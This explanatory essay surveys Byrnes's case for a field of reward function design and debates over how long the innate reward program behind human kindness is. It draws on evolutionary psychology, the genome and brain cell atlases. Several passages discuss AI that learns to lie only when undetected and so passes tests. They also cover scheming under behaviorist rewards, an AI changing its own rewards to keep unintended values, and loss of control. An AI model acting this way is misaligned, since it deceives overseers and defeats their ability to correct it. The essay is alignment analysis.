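Byrnes wants reward function design to become a field of research. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a typical 300-page reinforcement learning textbook spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in AI-influenced neuroscience, where researchers study how rewards change the cortex and basal ganglia but largely ignore how the hypothalamus and brainstem determine what gets rewarded. He criticises proposals by David Silver and Rich Sutton, Yann LeCun and Jeff Hawkins as cursory and flawed, but credits them for making proposals at all.

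A penalty for lying is one example of the difficulty. A developer can penalise only the lies that someone detects, so the penalty is really for getting caught. Suppose an AI gains 1 point from a lie but loses 10 if the lie is detected, which happens with probability q. The expected reward for lying is 1 − 10q, compared with 0 for telling the truth, so lying has the higher expected reward whenever q is below 10%. A penalty of 100 lowers that threshold to 1%, but the AI still gains from an undetectable lie. An AI might nevertheless learn a general dislike of lying, as many children do, especially if developers catch nearly all its early lies. Byrnes doubts that this would last, because the AI would learn from every undetected lie that lying works.

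His companion essay, *Reward Function Design*, explains why he thinks human rewards work differently. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the AI literature is behaviorist, and he expects all such functions to eventually produce AI that schemes. Human social rewards also respond to thoughts. For instance, someone might realise that a confusing remark they heard an hour ago was a compliment, and feel good at once although nothing around them has changed. A reward of this kind could, in principle, make a lie feel bad even when nobody will ever find out.

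Byrnes treats human social instincts as proof that some reward function can produce a mind that isn't ruthless. That is a fair reason to study them, but the proof applies only to people, and people are sometimes ruthless. Byrnes says only that the human reward function leads to compassion "at least, sometimes". He also accepts that there may be no reward function that can make a powerful AI care about people, and says that this would be worth knowing too.

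Even the right reward function wouldn't guarantee the right values. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they have learned to value not being addicted, even though their innate reward function would score the drug highly. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids, and so change their own rewards to match their values. This is usually admirable in a person, but an AI might do the same to protect values that its developers never intended. Byrnes therefore thinks the developers would have to solve this problem too.

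In the discussion of *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says the field should include inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, along with research on curiosity and on extra rewards that guide a learner towards a goal. He distinguishes the field from deciding what an AI's motives should be. The purpose of a reward function is to produce values that nobody knows how to write down. If someone could write the ideal motive directly as code, Byrnes points out in a comment on *Reward Function Design*, they could put it straight into the AI's planner and would not need a reward function.

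Byrnes is still revising his proposal. In May 2026 he published a third version of his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which suggests how innate circuits could produce compassion, spite and norm-following. A related post, *Social drives 1*, divides the main circuit's output into four kinds of reward, for sympathy, approval, schadenfreude and provocation. A developer would probably want to leave some of these proposed rewards out of an AI.

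### Brain-like AGI and language models

Byrnes's main concern is brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most of what people can do, such as inventing technologies and running companies. A brain-like AGI would do this with learning algorithms similar to the brain's. It would have a model of the world, a value function that evaluates plans, and rewards that keep training the value function. Nobody has built one. Byrnes sees it as a danger to prepare for, and doesn't recommend it as a way to make AI safe.

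He expects researchers to return to this kind of system because people can do things that language models could not do when he wrote in late 2025. For example, a person can learn to drive in about a week with little instruction, while companies have spent some 15 years and $5 billion teaching machines to drive. Commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* objected that new drivers have already spent years learning about the world, and that engineers designed cars and roads to suit human abilities. One of them doubted that better reward functions explain much of the gap between people and machines. The same objection applies to Marblestone's suggestion that the brain's training signals are an important reason why people learn from so little data.

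Byrnes worries less about language models because most of their behaviour comes from imitation. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text, and it can then write by outputting its predictions. A person who predicts what a friend will say next doesn't automatically say it, and Byrnes thinks that people imitate others only when they want to, because of what they have found rewarding in the past. He once estimated that the first stage of training gives a language model something like 400 trillion bits of information, while RLHF adds perhaps 10,000. He thinks 10,000 bits are enough to make some existing behaviours more common and others less so, but too few to build anything interesting from scratch.

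This comparison is hard to reconcile with his argument about AlphaZero, where changing one sign, a single bit, reverses the program's goal. The number of bits in a training signal is therefore a poor guide to how much the signal matters. If a language model has learned to imitate both kind and cruel people, a few thousand bits might be enough to determine which it usually resembles.

The difference between the two kinds of AI may also be shrinking. Byrnes says in *Reward Function Design* that his warning about scheming would apply equally to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. A commenter on his other essay notes that reinforcement learning is used more and more to train language models, and that many people expect it to be critical to making them better at carrying out tasks. Some of the rewards come from a second model, which judges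 outputs against a written list of principles. The commenter thinks such rewards have been studied as little as Byrnes says rewards for other kinds of AI have been.

Pope and Belrose based much of their optimism on language models. Byrnes argues that almost their whole essay would have to be discarded if developers trained future AI very differently, and he asked whether everyone could agree in advance to disown it in that case. Noosphere89 refused, saying that the case for easy alignment should hold for any AI whose values come mostly from its training data.

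Belrose defended experiments. Byrnes had objected that a brain-like AGI never stops learning, so even reading the morning newspaper would make it different from the system that developers had tested. She replied that developers could let it keep learning during the tests, in many different environments, and observe the results. She wrote that continual learning is known to be less stable, but that the instability should damage an AI's abilities as well as its alignment. She asked for a specific reason to think that it would harm alignment much more than abilities, in ways that developers couldn't notice. Byrnes's example of the penalty for lying suggests one possible reason, since an AI that learned to lie only when nobody could detect it would look honest in every test and lose none of its abilities.

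## Views that no short program would be enough

Byrnes, Belrose and Pope disagree about AI, but all three suppose that the innate part of human motivation is fairly small. Many evolutionary psychologists think it is much larger. Other critics accept that the program might be short but think human kindness also needed a particular history. Some psychologists doubt that people have a fixed reward function at all.

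### Many specialised mechanisms

Byrnes places the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller at the complex end of the range, opposite Cannell. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), Miller criticises shard theory for assuming that people inherit a few crude rewards and learn the rest. He would start, as biologists do with other animals, by asking what problem a behaviour evolved to solve. The evolved systems he proposes include ones for recognising relatives, detecting cheats, choosing mates and avoiding death.

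Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, gave the classic argument for this view. Different problems need different solutions, and a rule for choosing ripe fruit does not help in choosing a partner. A general learner also needs to know what counts as success, which its own experience may never reveal. For example, the harm from mating with a sibling appears mostly in the children, too late for the parents to learn from it. Natural selection acts over many generations, so it can produce an aversion that no individual could learn. If the mind has to solve hundreds of such problems, it may contain hundreds of specialised mechanisms, a view known as massive modularity.

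But a large number of mechanisms doesn't necessarily require a long program. Three hundred mechanisms of 100 lines each would take 30,000 lines, which is within the "tens of thousands" that Byrnes once guessed for all the reward circuits. In the comments on *The heritability of human values*, he gave a lower guess, perhaps thousands of lines, and estimated that an adult's likes and desires would take millions or billions. He pointed out that someone may like a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things without having 5,000 genes for them. Massive modularity is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that kindness takes hundreds of lines than to the claim that innate rewards are much simpler than adult values.

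Miller has another reason to expect complexity in social rewards. He suspects that the circuits that track what matters most for survival and reproduction resist manipulation, because other people would exploit any easy way to change what someone wants. If a smile were always rewarding, anyone could win loyalty by smiling. A check on whether the smile is sincere might then evolve, followed by another when people learn to fake sincerity. This is a good reason to expect social rewards to be more complicated than a taste for sugar, since con artists change their tactics when people learn to avoid them and food doesn't. But people could also learn many of the checks by being cheated.

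Miller's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which studies how genetic differences relate to differences in behaviour. Its central measure is heritability:

heritability = variance due to genetic differences / total variance in the trait.

He reports that political values are about 40% heritable and that the heritability of many traits rises between childhood and adulthood. He thinks a few simple rewards, fixed at birth, can't easily explain this.

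However, heritability doesn't measure how many mechanisms there are. Small inherited differences in a few rewards could make many values partly heritable, even if the program had no code for any of those values. Pope explains the similarity of separated twins this way. One commenter compared such differences to the settings that engineers adjust in machine learning, such as the strength of an AI's curiosity. A mechanism that was identical in everyone would add nothing to heritability, however complicated it was.

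Byrnes also finds the rise in heritability with age unsurprising. A child whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing may not hear any at home. By adulthood, the same person has met many more ideas and can keep the appealing ones. He adds that innate rewards change as the body develops, for instance at puberty. Pope replied to Miller that shard theory is mostly about how genes can influence values and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability.

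The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Innateness in Mind* that people share with other mammals separate innate systems for food, water, warmth, fear, anger, mating and the care of offspring. Each has its own triggers, and many have their own way of learning. For example, a person may need to try a new taste several times before liking it, but a single night of vomiting after eating chicken can make chicken repulsive. All the systems produce a feeling that something is good or bad, and this common output lets an animal compare food with safety. If he is right, a list of rewards attached to one general learner would leave out the innate knowledge that is in the learning rules.

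Carruthers thinks that people have innate social motives too, and that these fit life in small tribes. One set makes people kind to members of their own group. Another prepares them to become hostile to outsiders who compete with them or threaten them. He denies that people have a drive to kill outsiders comparable to hunger, and thinks that their default attitude to outsiders is closer to indifference. A very rough version would be:

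```
if in_my_group(person):
    send_reward(good_fortune(person))
else if threatens_us(group_of(person)):
    lower(empathy)
    raise(hostility)
```

The five lines depend heavily on `in_my_group()`. Carruthers argues that infants have an innate system that identifies social groups from cues such as language, shared activity, friendly behaviour and clothing. A biologist would have to count that system as well. It may also be hard to extract a program for kindness alone, because the same membership test in the sketch controls both kindness and hostility.

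Yet Carruthers also provides one of the best replies to the idea that each human value needs its own mechanism. He proposes that people have a single, general system that makes things feel better when they believe those things are good. Placebos relieve pain partly in this way, and people enjoy a wine more when they think it was expensive. A simplified rule might be

felt value = (1 − b) × sensed value + b × expected value,

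where b sets the influence of belief. Suppose a bitter food has a sensed value of −2, but a child expects a value of +5 because the adults all praise it. With b = 0.3, the felt value is −1.4 + 1.5 = +0.1, so the food becomes slightly pleasant. Further meals and other people's approval can then strengthen the taste. Carruthers thinks that the same system helps people absorb their group's norms, including rules that nobody could have predicted from the genome. If so, one line of code could help to explain thousands of cultural values.

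This proposal is hard to reconcile with Miller's argument about manipulation, because a manipulator would want people's rewards to change with the opinions of others. Carruthers recognises this problem and answers that the true value of a food or custom is often hidden, so people usually do better by trusting the group. He believes that humans have both specialised circuits and a general readiness to adopt local values. How much each contributes to human kindness matters more for the length of the program than the total number of innate mechanisms.

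### Kindness as an accident of history

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, would be worried even if the program were very short. According to AI Frontiers' summary, their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Their pessimism draws on Yudkowsky's claims, made since the late 2000s, that human value is complex and fragile.

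The first claim is that no short statement captures everything people care about. A world with the greatest possible happiness might contain nothing but drugged people in beds. Adding freedom, friendship and discovery to the description could still leave out something important. The second claim is that one omission can ruin the result. In Yudkowsky's example, a powerful AI with every human value except the desire to avoid boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

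Complex values could come from a short reward function, much as AlphaZero learned complex chess knowledge from a simple reward. The fragility of human values is a greater difficulty than their complexity. If the reward function lacks whatever makes people get bored, the AI might learn every other value and still produce the repetitive future Yudkowsky describes.

Yudkowsky and Soares see kindness as a by-product of how evolution happened to solve certain problems. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, and kindness helped with that because early humans lived in small groups, among relatives and people they would meet again. Carruthers suggests that people came to hold their group's values sincerely because anyone who only pretended would have had to be constantly on guard, and others would probably have noticed. An AI in training has no relatives and may be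 a much better actor, so its training might lead to a solution that doesn't involve caring about anyone.

Such a difference could be hard to see at first. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that small deviations from what developers want can become very large once an AI is more capable. He compared this to the human taste for sweet food, which evolved in a very different environment. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page in the book's online supplement, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone, but adds that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. The book's objection to AI isn't based on AI being nonhuman, and another page of the supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, rejects the view that AIs are bad and humans good.

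A simple calculation separates fragility from length. Suppose a reward function involves N yes-or-no choices, and it produces kindness only if k of them are right. Someone who chose at random would succeed with probability

P = 2⁻ᵏ.

The chance of success depends on k, the number of choices that matter, and not on N, the total number of choices, so a shorter program can be far harder to find. If a program has 3,000 choices but only ten matter for kindness, about one random attempt in a thousand will succeed. If it has 100 choices and all of them matter, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. Nobody knows how large k is for human kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires it to be large, while the argument that many reward functions would work requires it to be small.

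Developers don't have to choose at random, because they can study people, as Byrnes proposes. A historical explanation of kindness doesn't show that the code is impossible to reproduce, just as an invention made by accident can still be copied.

Copying the code might not be enough, however. Miller reports another idea from Cosmides and Tooby, that the genome leaves out any information the environment can reliably supply. For example, it needn't specify everything about how objects move, because every child will see objects moving. The program for kindness may similarly rely on years of dependence on a parent, or on playmates of roughly equal strength. It could be short because a human childhood provides so much of the information, and an engineer who ran the same code in a data centre would have to supply what the genome leaves out.

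Some evidence also suggests that kindness is less of an accident than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Carruthers notes that marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys that raise their young cooperatively, carry other group members' infants and offer food without being asked. Other apes do nothing comparable, so these habits probably evolved separately in the monkeys and in humans. This suggests that helpful behaviour can evolve in more than one way. But both cases involve social primates with helpless young, so we can infer little from them about an AI that never had to raise a child.

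### Rewards that depend on goals

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, psychologists at Oxford, question whether there is a fixed reward function to write down. Their 2019 paper, *Where does value come from?*, describes what they call the reward paradox. Nature doesn't give out points as a video game does, so the brain has to work out what sensations like the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace are worth. They accept that evolution built machinery to do this for hunger and tiredness. But a hamburger is worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and it seems strange to treat a moral attitude as part of the outside world.

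They suggest that the brain compares its current state with desired states, or setpoints, and that reward is progress towards them. In a simple version of their mathematics, θᵢ is the current level of some need, θᵢ* is the setpoint, and the distance between them is

δ = √(Σ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²).

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

R = δ(before) − δ(after).

Suppose an animal is four units short of water and three short of food, so δ = 5. One unit of water would reduce the distance to about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food instead would reduce it only to about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink first. If it already had enough water, another unit would take it past the setpoint and the reward would be negative.

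Juechems and Summerfield extend this idea to goals that people learn, such as financial security, moral worth or a career. A student who decides to become a lawyer will find passing an exam rewarding because it brings her closer to law school. As evidence, they describe a brain-imaging study in which people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal, so participants had to keep the numbers balanced. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, tracked how much each choice corrected an imbalance, independently of the total number of animals. Juechems and Summerfield call this evidence preliminary, partly because the animals were ultimately worth money. The pay rule also rewarded balance, so the study doesn't show that people seek balance for its own sake.

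A short program can include rewards that depend on the state of the body. The toy hunger rule already had a variable for the body's shortage of energy, and Juechems and Summerfield say it is safe to assume that the setpoints for food and water are innate. In a 2020 seminar, Juechems objected that a single "monolithic" reward function is often infeasible when the value of an action changes with time or context. But a program can take time and context as inputs, just as it can take age as an input to explain puberty. The extra inputs make the program somewhat longer, but it is still a fixed rule.

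Learned goals are harder to account for. The formula for R would take one or two lines of code, but you could learn almost nothing from it about what anyone wants, because it rewards progress toward whatever goal a person has learned, including revenge. If most human rewards work like this, an AI could have exactly the same rule as a person and still not be kind, because kindness would depend on which goals it had learned.

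The program picture has a good reply, which is that these rewards may be what reinforcement learning already calls value. In a common method, called temporal-difference learning, a learner adjusts itself according to

r + V(after) − V(before),

where r is the reward it has just received and V is its value function. When r is zero, only the change in V remains. If V is simply the negative of the distance to a goal, this change equals Juechems and Summerfield's R. The student's pleasure at passing the exam could therefore come from a learned value function, and the innate reward function could remain short.

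The two accounts still make different predictions. In standard reinforcement learning, innate reward keeps correcting the value function, so a goal that never leads to any innate reward should eventually lose its appeal. If people can set goals independently, they could pursue a goal all their lives even if it never led to innate reward.

Juechems and Summerfield don't settle which is right, because they have no complete account of where goals come from. They note that if rewards are only progress towards goals, it would be circular to say that people choose goals for their rewards. They suggest that basic needs may lead to simple goals and then to more complex ones, and that friends and advertisers also influence people. But they admit that "we do not know how goals are computed". If all goals grow out of basic needs, the innate program is still their source. If people also copy goals or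 choose them arbitrarily, the program needs a rule for adopting goals, perhaps like Carruthers's rule about belief. That rule might be short too, but its results would depend heavily on the culture around the learner.

They also leave room in their theory for ordinary innate rewards, accepting that some behaviour comes from liking alone, regardless of the distance to a setpoint. For example, hungry animals consume saccharin although it has no nutritional value, and people eat dessert when they are full.

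### Emotions built from learned concepts

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that people are born with separate circuits for emotions such as fear and anger. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly predicts what the body will need, and this produces general feelings that vary in pleasantness and intensity. People then use concepts from their culture to turn these feelings into particular emotions. A racing heart might become fear on a cliff path and excitement at a concert. Barrett argues that researchers haven't found any single pattern in the body or brain that marks every instance of fear, and that this variation makes sense if people construct each instance from the situation and their past experience.

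If compassion is also a construction, researchers who search the hypothalamus for a compassion program won't find one. But on Barrett's view, the innate program could be even shorter than Byrnes thinks, if the innate part of emotion amounts to pleasantness and intensity. That program couldn't explain why people are kind, because their kindness would come mostly from how they learn and what their culture teaches them. This would support Noosphere89's view that people learn most of their social motives.

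Carruthers rejects this kind of theory. He says critics have successfully challenged it many times, and that it obviously fails to cover hunger and thirst. He makes this criticism only in a footnote, which cites other critics without working through the evidence, and a constructionist could reply that hunger isn't an emotion. Even so, people may construct the categories of emotion while still having many specific innate rewards.

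Byrnes's theory requires only that the rewards be innate. A circuit that made another person's distress unpleasant could help produce kindness even if it didn't match the English word "compassion", and different cultures could develop different emotions from it. His theory would be much harder to defend if no innate circuit responded to other people. In that case, a baby would have to learn to value its mother only because she brings warmth and milk, and the mother would have to learn to value the baby in some similarly indirect way. This is hard to believe of mammals in general, since many mothers care for their first litter without a culture to teach them how.

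## What the genome and cell atlases say about size

The published line counts are guesses. Biologists can count the letters of the human genome, which has to contain the instructions for every innate reward, and they can count the kinds of cell in each part of a brain. Both counts limit how long the program could be, but neither measures its length directly.

### How much code would fit in the genome

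The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, so it takes two bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes.

In his interview with Marblestone, Patel gave the genome's size as 3 gigabytes. That is right if each base takes up a whole byte, but one byte can hold four bases.

Program text takes very little space by comparison. If an average line has 40 characters and compression reduces each character to about 1.5 bits, a line takes about 60 bits.

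| Length of program | Compressed size | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lines | 2 kilobytes | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 lines | 7.5 kilobytes | 0.001% |
| 10,000 lines | 75 kilobytes | 0.01% |
| 30,000 lines | 225 kilobytes | 0.03% |
| 1 million lines | 7.5 megabytes | 1% |

The genome could easily hold a program as long as any of the published guesses, which range from dozens of lines to tens of thousands. Even if only a tenth of the genome did anything useful, 10,000 lines would take up just 0.1% of that tenth. So the size of the genome doesn't help us choose between the guesses.

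The table assumes that the genome stores instructions as efficiently as compressed text does, which is unlikely. A line such as "if the fat hormone is low" needs a receptor that detects the hormone. A receptor made of 400 amino acids takes 1,200 bases, or 2,400 bits, which is 40 times as many as the compressed line of text. If each of 10,000 lines needed its own gene of that size, the genes would still occupy only about 0.4% of the genome. But people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and many of those keep cells alive in every tissue. A program with tens of thousands of lines would have to reuse the same genes in different combinations, as software reuses functions. The number of genes is therefore a tighter limit than the number of bases, but it doesn't rule out any of the guesses.

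Patel asked how many DNA bases specify the steering areas, and Marblestone had no estimate. He pointed out that people share many genes with yeast, because any cell has to get energy, recycle waste and replicate. He suggested finding the genes that distinguish the cell types of the steering areas and control their wiring, then comparing how much of the genome they occupy with how much is occupied by the genes that distinguish one area of cortex from another.

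Marblestone also said that only a tiny number of genes separates people from chimpanzees, and that these must account for changes in the cortex and the social instincts. This limits how much code our ancestors could have added since the two species split. If human kindness depends mainly on older circuits, such as those for parental care, the comparison with chimpanzees can't show how long the code for those circuits is.

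### The genomic bottleneck

The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, so a list of where every connection goes would need

100 trillion × 36 bits ≈ 450 terabytes,

which is more than half a million times what the genome can hold. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Since the genome can't contain a full wiring diagram, it has to contain rules that each apply to a great many neurons. Zador didn't conclude that animals are born as blank slates. He argued that much of their behaviour is innate and that evolution compressed it into wiring rules.

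Cell types make this compression possible, because a rule such as "cells of type A connect to cells of type B" covers every cell of both types. The mouse brain has more than 5,300 known types, which gives about 28 million ordered pairs. A table with one yes-or-no entry for each pair would take 3.5 megabytes, less than 0.5% of the human genome. The table would still be over 40 times the size of the 10,000-line program, so wiring by cell type could still require a long program. But the table could be compressed a great deal, since most types never come into contact.

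The genome's limited size is weaker evidence about adult values. Byrnes guessed that they would take anywhere from millions to billions of lines of code. A billion lines would need about ten times the space the genome has, but a few million would fit.

A compact rule could give the cortex some useful wiring before birth, so the genomic bottleneck does not establish Byrnes's view that the cortex starts out random. If part of human kindness came from that wiring, even a perfect copy of the reward function would not include that part.

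Some of the genome's instructions are also for building the brain. Each developing cell has to become the right type for its location, but it can detect only itself and its neighbours, and chemical signals fade with distance. Kerstjens, Zador and colleagues have a new theory of how cells manage this, described by Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. The cortex needs instructions for building it as much as the hypothalamus does, and someone writing a reward function for an AI could leave them out.

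### How an atlas defines a cell type

For about a century, neuroscientists sorted neurons mainly by their shape, connections, electrical behaviour and a few marker proteins. In the retina, this method revealed dozens of types, many with a specific job in vision. The retina researcher Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) describes how later evidence contradicted the expectation that the cortex would be the most varied part of the brain.

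The newer method uses RNA, the copies that a cell makes of the genes it is using. Researchers extract the nuclei from brain tissue, capture them in tiny droplets and read the RNA from each one. Every cell then becomes a list of numbers,

x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_G),

where xᵢ is the amount of RNA from gene i and G is the number of genes. Software groups cells with similar lists, and each group that is distinct enough counts as a type. Other methods measure RNA in thin slices of brain, which shows where each type is.

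A brain doesn't have one exact number of cell types, because researchers partly choose how distinct two groups of cells must be to count as separate types. A stricter threshold merges more groups and gives a lower count. Comparisons between regions are more reliable than the total if researchers apply the same threshold everywhere.

*Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain* (Siegel, 2023) reports that the project took six years and covered 32 million cells. The atlas has more than 5,300 cell types. According to The Scientist's *A Cell by Cell Map of the Entire Mouse Brain*, the researchers had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex, but Hongkui Zeng, one of the project's leaders, said the cell types and their organisation turned out to be very different.

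Chen and Macosko find the same pattern in several mouse atlases. Different areas of cortex contain largely the same cell types in somewhat different proportions, and the striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum are also repetitive. But most of the small divisions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own types. These data come from mice, so they can't show how many types humans use for guilt or compassion. They do suggest that a mammal's genome contains many more specialised instructions for the hypothalamus and brainstem than their small size would lead us to expect.

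### Copies in the cortex, variety in the hypothalamus

Chen and Macosko, who work at the Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, explain the pattern with Byrnes's division of the brain. They propose that learning areas grow by making more copies of the same cells, while steering areas grow by adding new types. Their paper is a review that other scientists have not yet formally checked. The claim takes the form of a power law,

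T = aNᵇ,

where T is the number of cell types in a region, N is the number of neurons and a is a constant. The exponent b determines how fast the variety increases. Chen and Macosko describe the growth as sublinear in learning areas, which means that b is below 1, and superlinear in steering areas, where b is above 1. Their text gives no values for b. As an illustration, if b were 0.2, a region with 100 times as many neurons would have about 2.5 times as many types. If b were 1.2, it would have about 250 times as many.

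The superlinear half is a surprisingly strong claim. If a steering region were made of small clusters, each with its own types, doubling the number of clusters would double both neurons and types, and b would be exactly 1. For b to be above 1, larger regions must have fewer neurons per type. Chen and Macosko compare regions within the mouse brain, so the result could also depend on where anatomists draw the boundaries. The broad contrast between repetitive and varied regions doesn't depend on an exact law.

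Their explanation for the learning areas is persuasive. The human cortex grew to twice the size of the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mostly because the cells that produce neurons divided more. Marblestone told Patel that AI code is similar, in that a programmer needs hardly any more Python for a network with eight layers than for one with three. Steering areas can't grow this way if each new reflex or drive has its own inputs, outputs and timing. Chen and Macosko compare steering areas to tax software, which has to handle many arbitrary rules one by one.

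Their division of regions largely follows Byrnes's, with the pallidum, a group of structures beneath the cortex, on the steering side. They include the thalamus, which passes sensory information to the cortex, among the areas with the most diverse cells, but it is on neither side of the division. If the thalamus isn't part of the steering system, its variety must have some other cause. The retina also has many specialised cells, which detect things like motion and don't reward anything. Cell variety is therefore better evidence of specialised, genetically wired circuits in general than of a large reward function.

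Chen and Macosko's agreement with Byrnes isn't independent confirmation. They cite him for the two subsystems and thank him for inspiration, extensive discussions and help with the writing. They also thank Marblestone, who, in Asterisk, had already used an earlier atlas by Chen and colleagues to support Byrnes's theory. Another supporter, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, used to regard cell types as an "implementation detail". In an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he says conversations with Byrnes, Marblestone, Zador and others changed his mind.

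The cell data depend less on Byrnes's categories than the interpretation does, because the software sorted cells by their RNA. A stronger test would examine what the newly found cell types do, especially whether they send training signals to the learning areas.

If Chen and Macosko are right, the innate reward function is complicated. They list aversions ranging from itch and bitter tastes to loneliness and embarrassment, and count compassion and curiosity among the innate drives. They suggest AI may be hard to align partly because developers train powerful learners without the many competing drives animals have. But the social part of a large reward function could still be small.

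### From hunger cells to code

The AgRP neurons that drive hunger show how much code a single cell type might need. They are in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus. According to *Neuroendocrinology of Energy Homeostasis*, a textbook chapter, they extend branches into a neighbouring area where the blood-brain barrier is leaky, so hormones in the blood can reach them. Ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, makes them more active, while leptin from body fat and insulin from the pancreas make them less active. They also respond to food cues, calories in the gut and the BNC2 neurons.

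Active AgRP neurons release three chemicals. GABA inhibits other neurons for a few thousandths of a second. Neuropeptide Y, or NPY, stimulates eating and lasts for minutes. The third chemical, AgRP itself, blocks a receptor through which neighbouring cells, called POMC neurons, would otherwise reduce appetite. The AgRP neurons also help the body save energy and put off functions that can wait. The following pseudocode expands the earlier toy rule:

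```
hunger = a*ghrelin() - b*leptin() - c*insulin()
hunger -= d*calories_in_gut()
hunger -= e*food_cue()*expected_calories()
hunger -= f*bnc2_activity()
if hunger > 0:
    inhibit(target_cells)        # GABA
    increase(appetite)           # NPY
    block(fullness_receptor)     # AgRP
    lower(energy_use)
    lower(fertility)
    lower(pain)
    raise(reward_for_eating)
```

The program has 12 lines, and only the last one directly changes what the animal finds rewarding. The letters a to f set the strength of each input, and a wrong setting could do serious damage. For example, if b were too small, the animal would keep eating when it already had plenty of fat. `expected_calories()` isn't innate, because mice have to learn which foods nourish them.

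Adding delays, rhythms and competition with thirst or fear would make the program longer. Simulating all the chemistry inside the cells would make it longer still, but much of that chemistry is how neurons carry out the rule, and a computer could carry it out another way.

If the hypothalamus had 300 groups of cells like this one, 12 lines for each would make 3,600 lines, close to Byrnes's guess of a few thousand for the whole hypothalamus. But the match is not independent evidence, because Byrnes worked through the same neurons before he made his guess. The number 300 may also be too low, because biologists distinguish 55 groups of neurons in and around the paraventricular nucleus, which is just one of the parts of the hypothalamus that AgRP neurons influence.

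### Why a cell type is not a line of code

Patel asked Marblestone why each reward function would need its own type of cell. Marblestone answered that innate wiring requires cells to recognise each other. If one cell has a certain protein on its surface and another has the matching receptor, the two can connect when they meet, without any learning. The cortex needs far fewer of these matching molecules because experience adjusts its connections.

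On this explanation, a cell type works more like an address than an instruction. It lets the genome connect the right cells, but the number of lines of code depends on what those cells then do. AgRP neurons, for example, are a single type but needed 12 lines. POMC neurons are a separate type, but the two types largely carry out opposite halves of one rule, which is to eat when energy is low and stop when it is high. A programmer can write the second half with a minus sign, while the brain uses a separate group of cells.

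Some cell types may do the same thing and differ only because they developed in different places. Counting them separately would raise the total without adding to the program. Other types are easy to overlook because a typical steering type is rare and may have only a few thousand neurons.

The same cells can also produce different priorities at different times. Chen and Macosko point out that puberty, body fat and social dominance change the strength of innate drives, and they compare this to changing the value of a variable in a program. An adolescent's new interests may therefore come from a few changed settings rather than a new set of cells for each interest.

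A brain atlas also leaves out some of the detectors. Chen and Macosko report that researchers have produced thirst, itch, nausea and air hunger in rodents by stimulating particular groups of cells. The air hunger study they cite was on sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, whose cell bodies lie outside the brain.

The greatest difficulty is that much of the steering system has nothing to do with reward. To swallow, an animal has to contract dozens of muscles in the right order. A circuit in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, controls the sequence, coordinates it with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway, and adjusts it to what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko say that the steering areas run hundreds of such patterns. Those circuits may need many cell types, but they don't teach the animal what to want, and an AI without an animal's body could do without them.

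The same areas also affect feelings. Doctors have caused shame and despair in patients by electrically stimulating the hypothalamus or midbrain. But an electrode stimulates many cell types at once, so we can't tell from these cases how many cell types each feeling requires.

A rough formula brings these uncertainties together:

reward lines = steering types × lines per type × share concerned with reward.

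Suppose that 3,000 of the mouse's cell types are steering neurons, that each type needs one to ten lines of code, and that a tenth of those lines concern reward. The reward function would then have 300 to 3,000 lines. If half the lines concerned reward, it would have 1,500 to 15,000. None of the three inputs has been measured, and the numbers may be different for a human brain.

The number of cell types is further evidence against the lowest guess for the whole reward system, a few dozen lines. Even at one line per type, that guess implies that only about one steering cell type in a hundred is involved in reward. That share seems too small, because researchers have already linked many separate drives to particular cells. The number of types can't be used to test Byrnes's guess of hundreds of lines for compassion and norm-following, because compassion might depend on five cell types or on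 several hundred.

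## How a fixed circuit could respond to learned concepts

Suppose a small group of cells in the hypothalamus makes it unpleasant to know that a friend is sad. Something has to activate those cells at the right moment, but the genome can't connect them directly to the neurons that represent "my friend is sad", because those neurons get their meaning only through experience. Anyone who thinks that human kindness depends on a short innate program has to explain how the program gets the information that a friend is sad.

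Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in March 2025, he imagines an acquaintance, Rita, making a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He understands the remark only because he has learned about Rita, politics and grammar. In his brain, that understanding is a pattern of activity among a huge number of unlabelled connections, and a fixed circuit somehow reacts to it.

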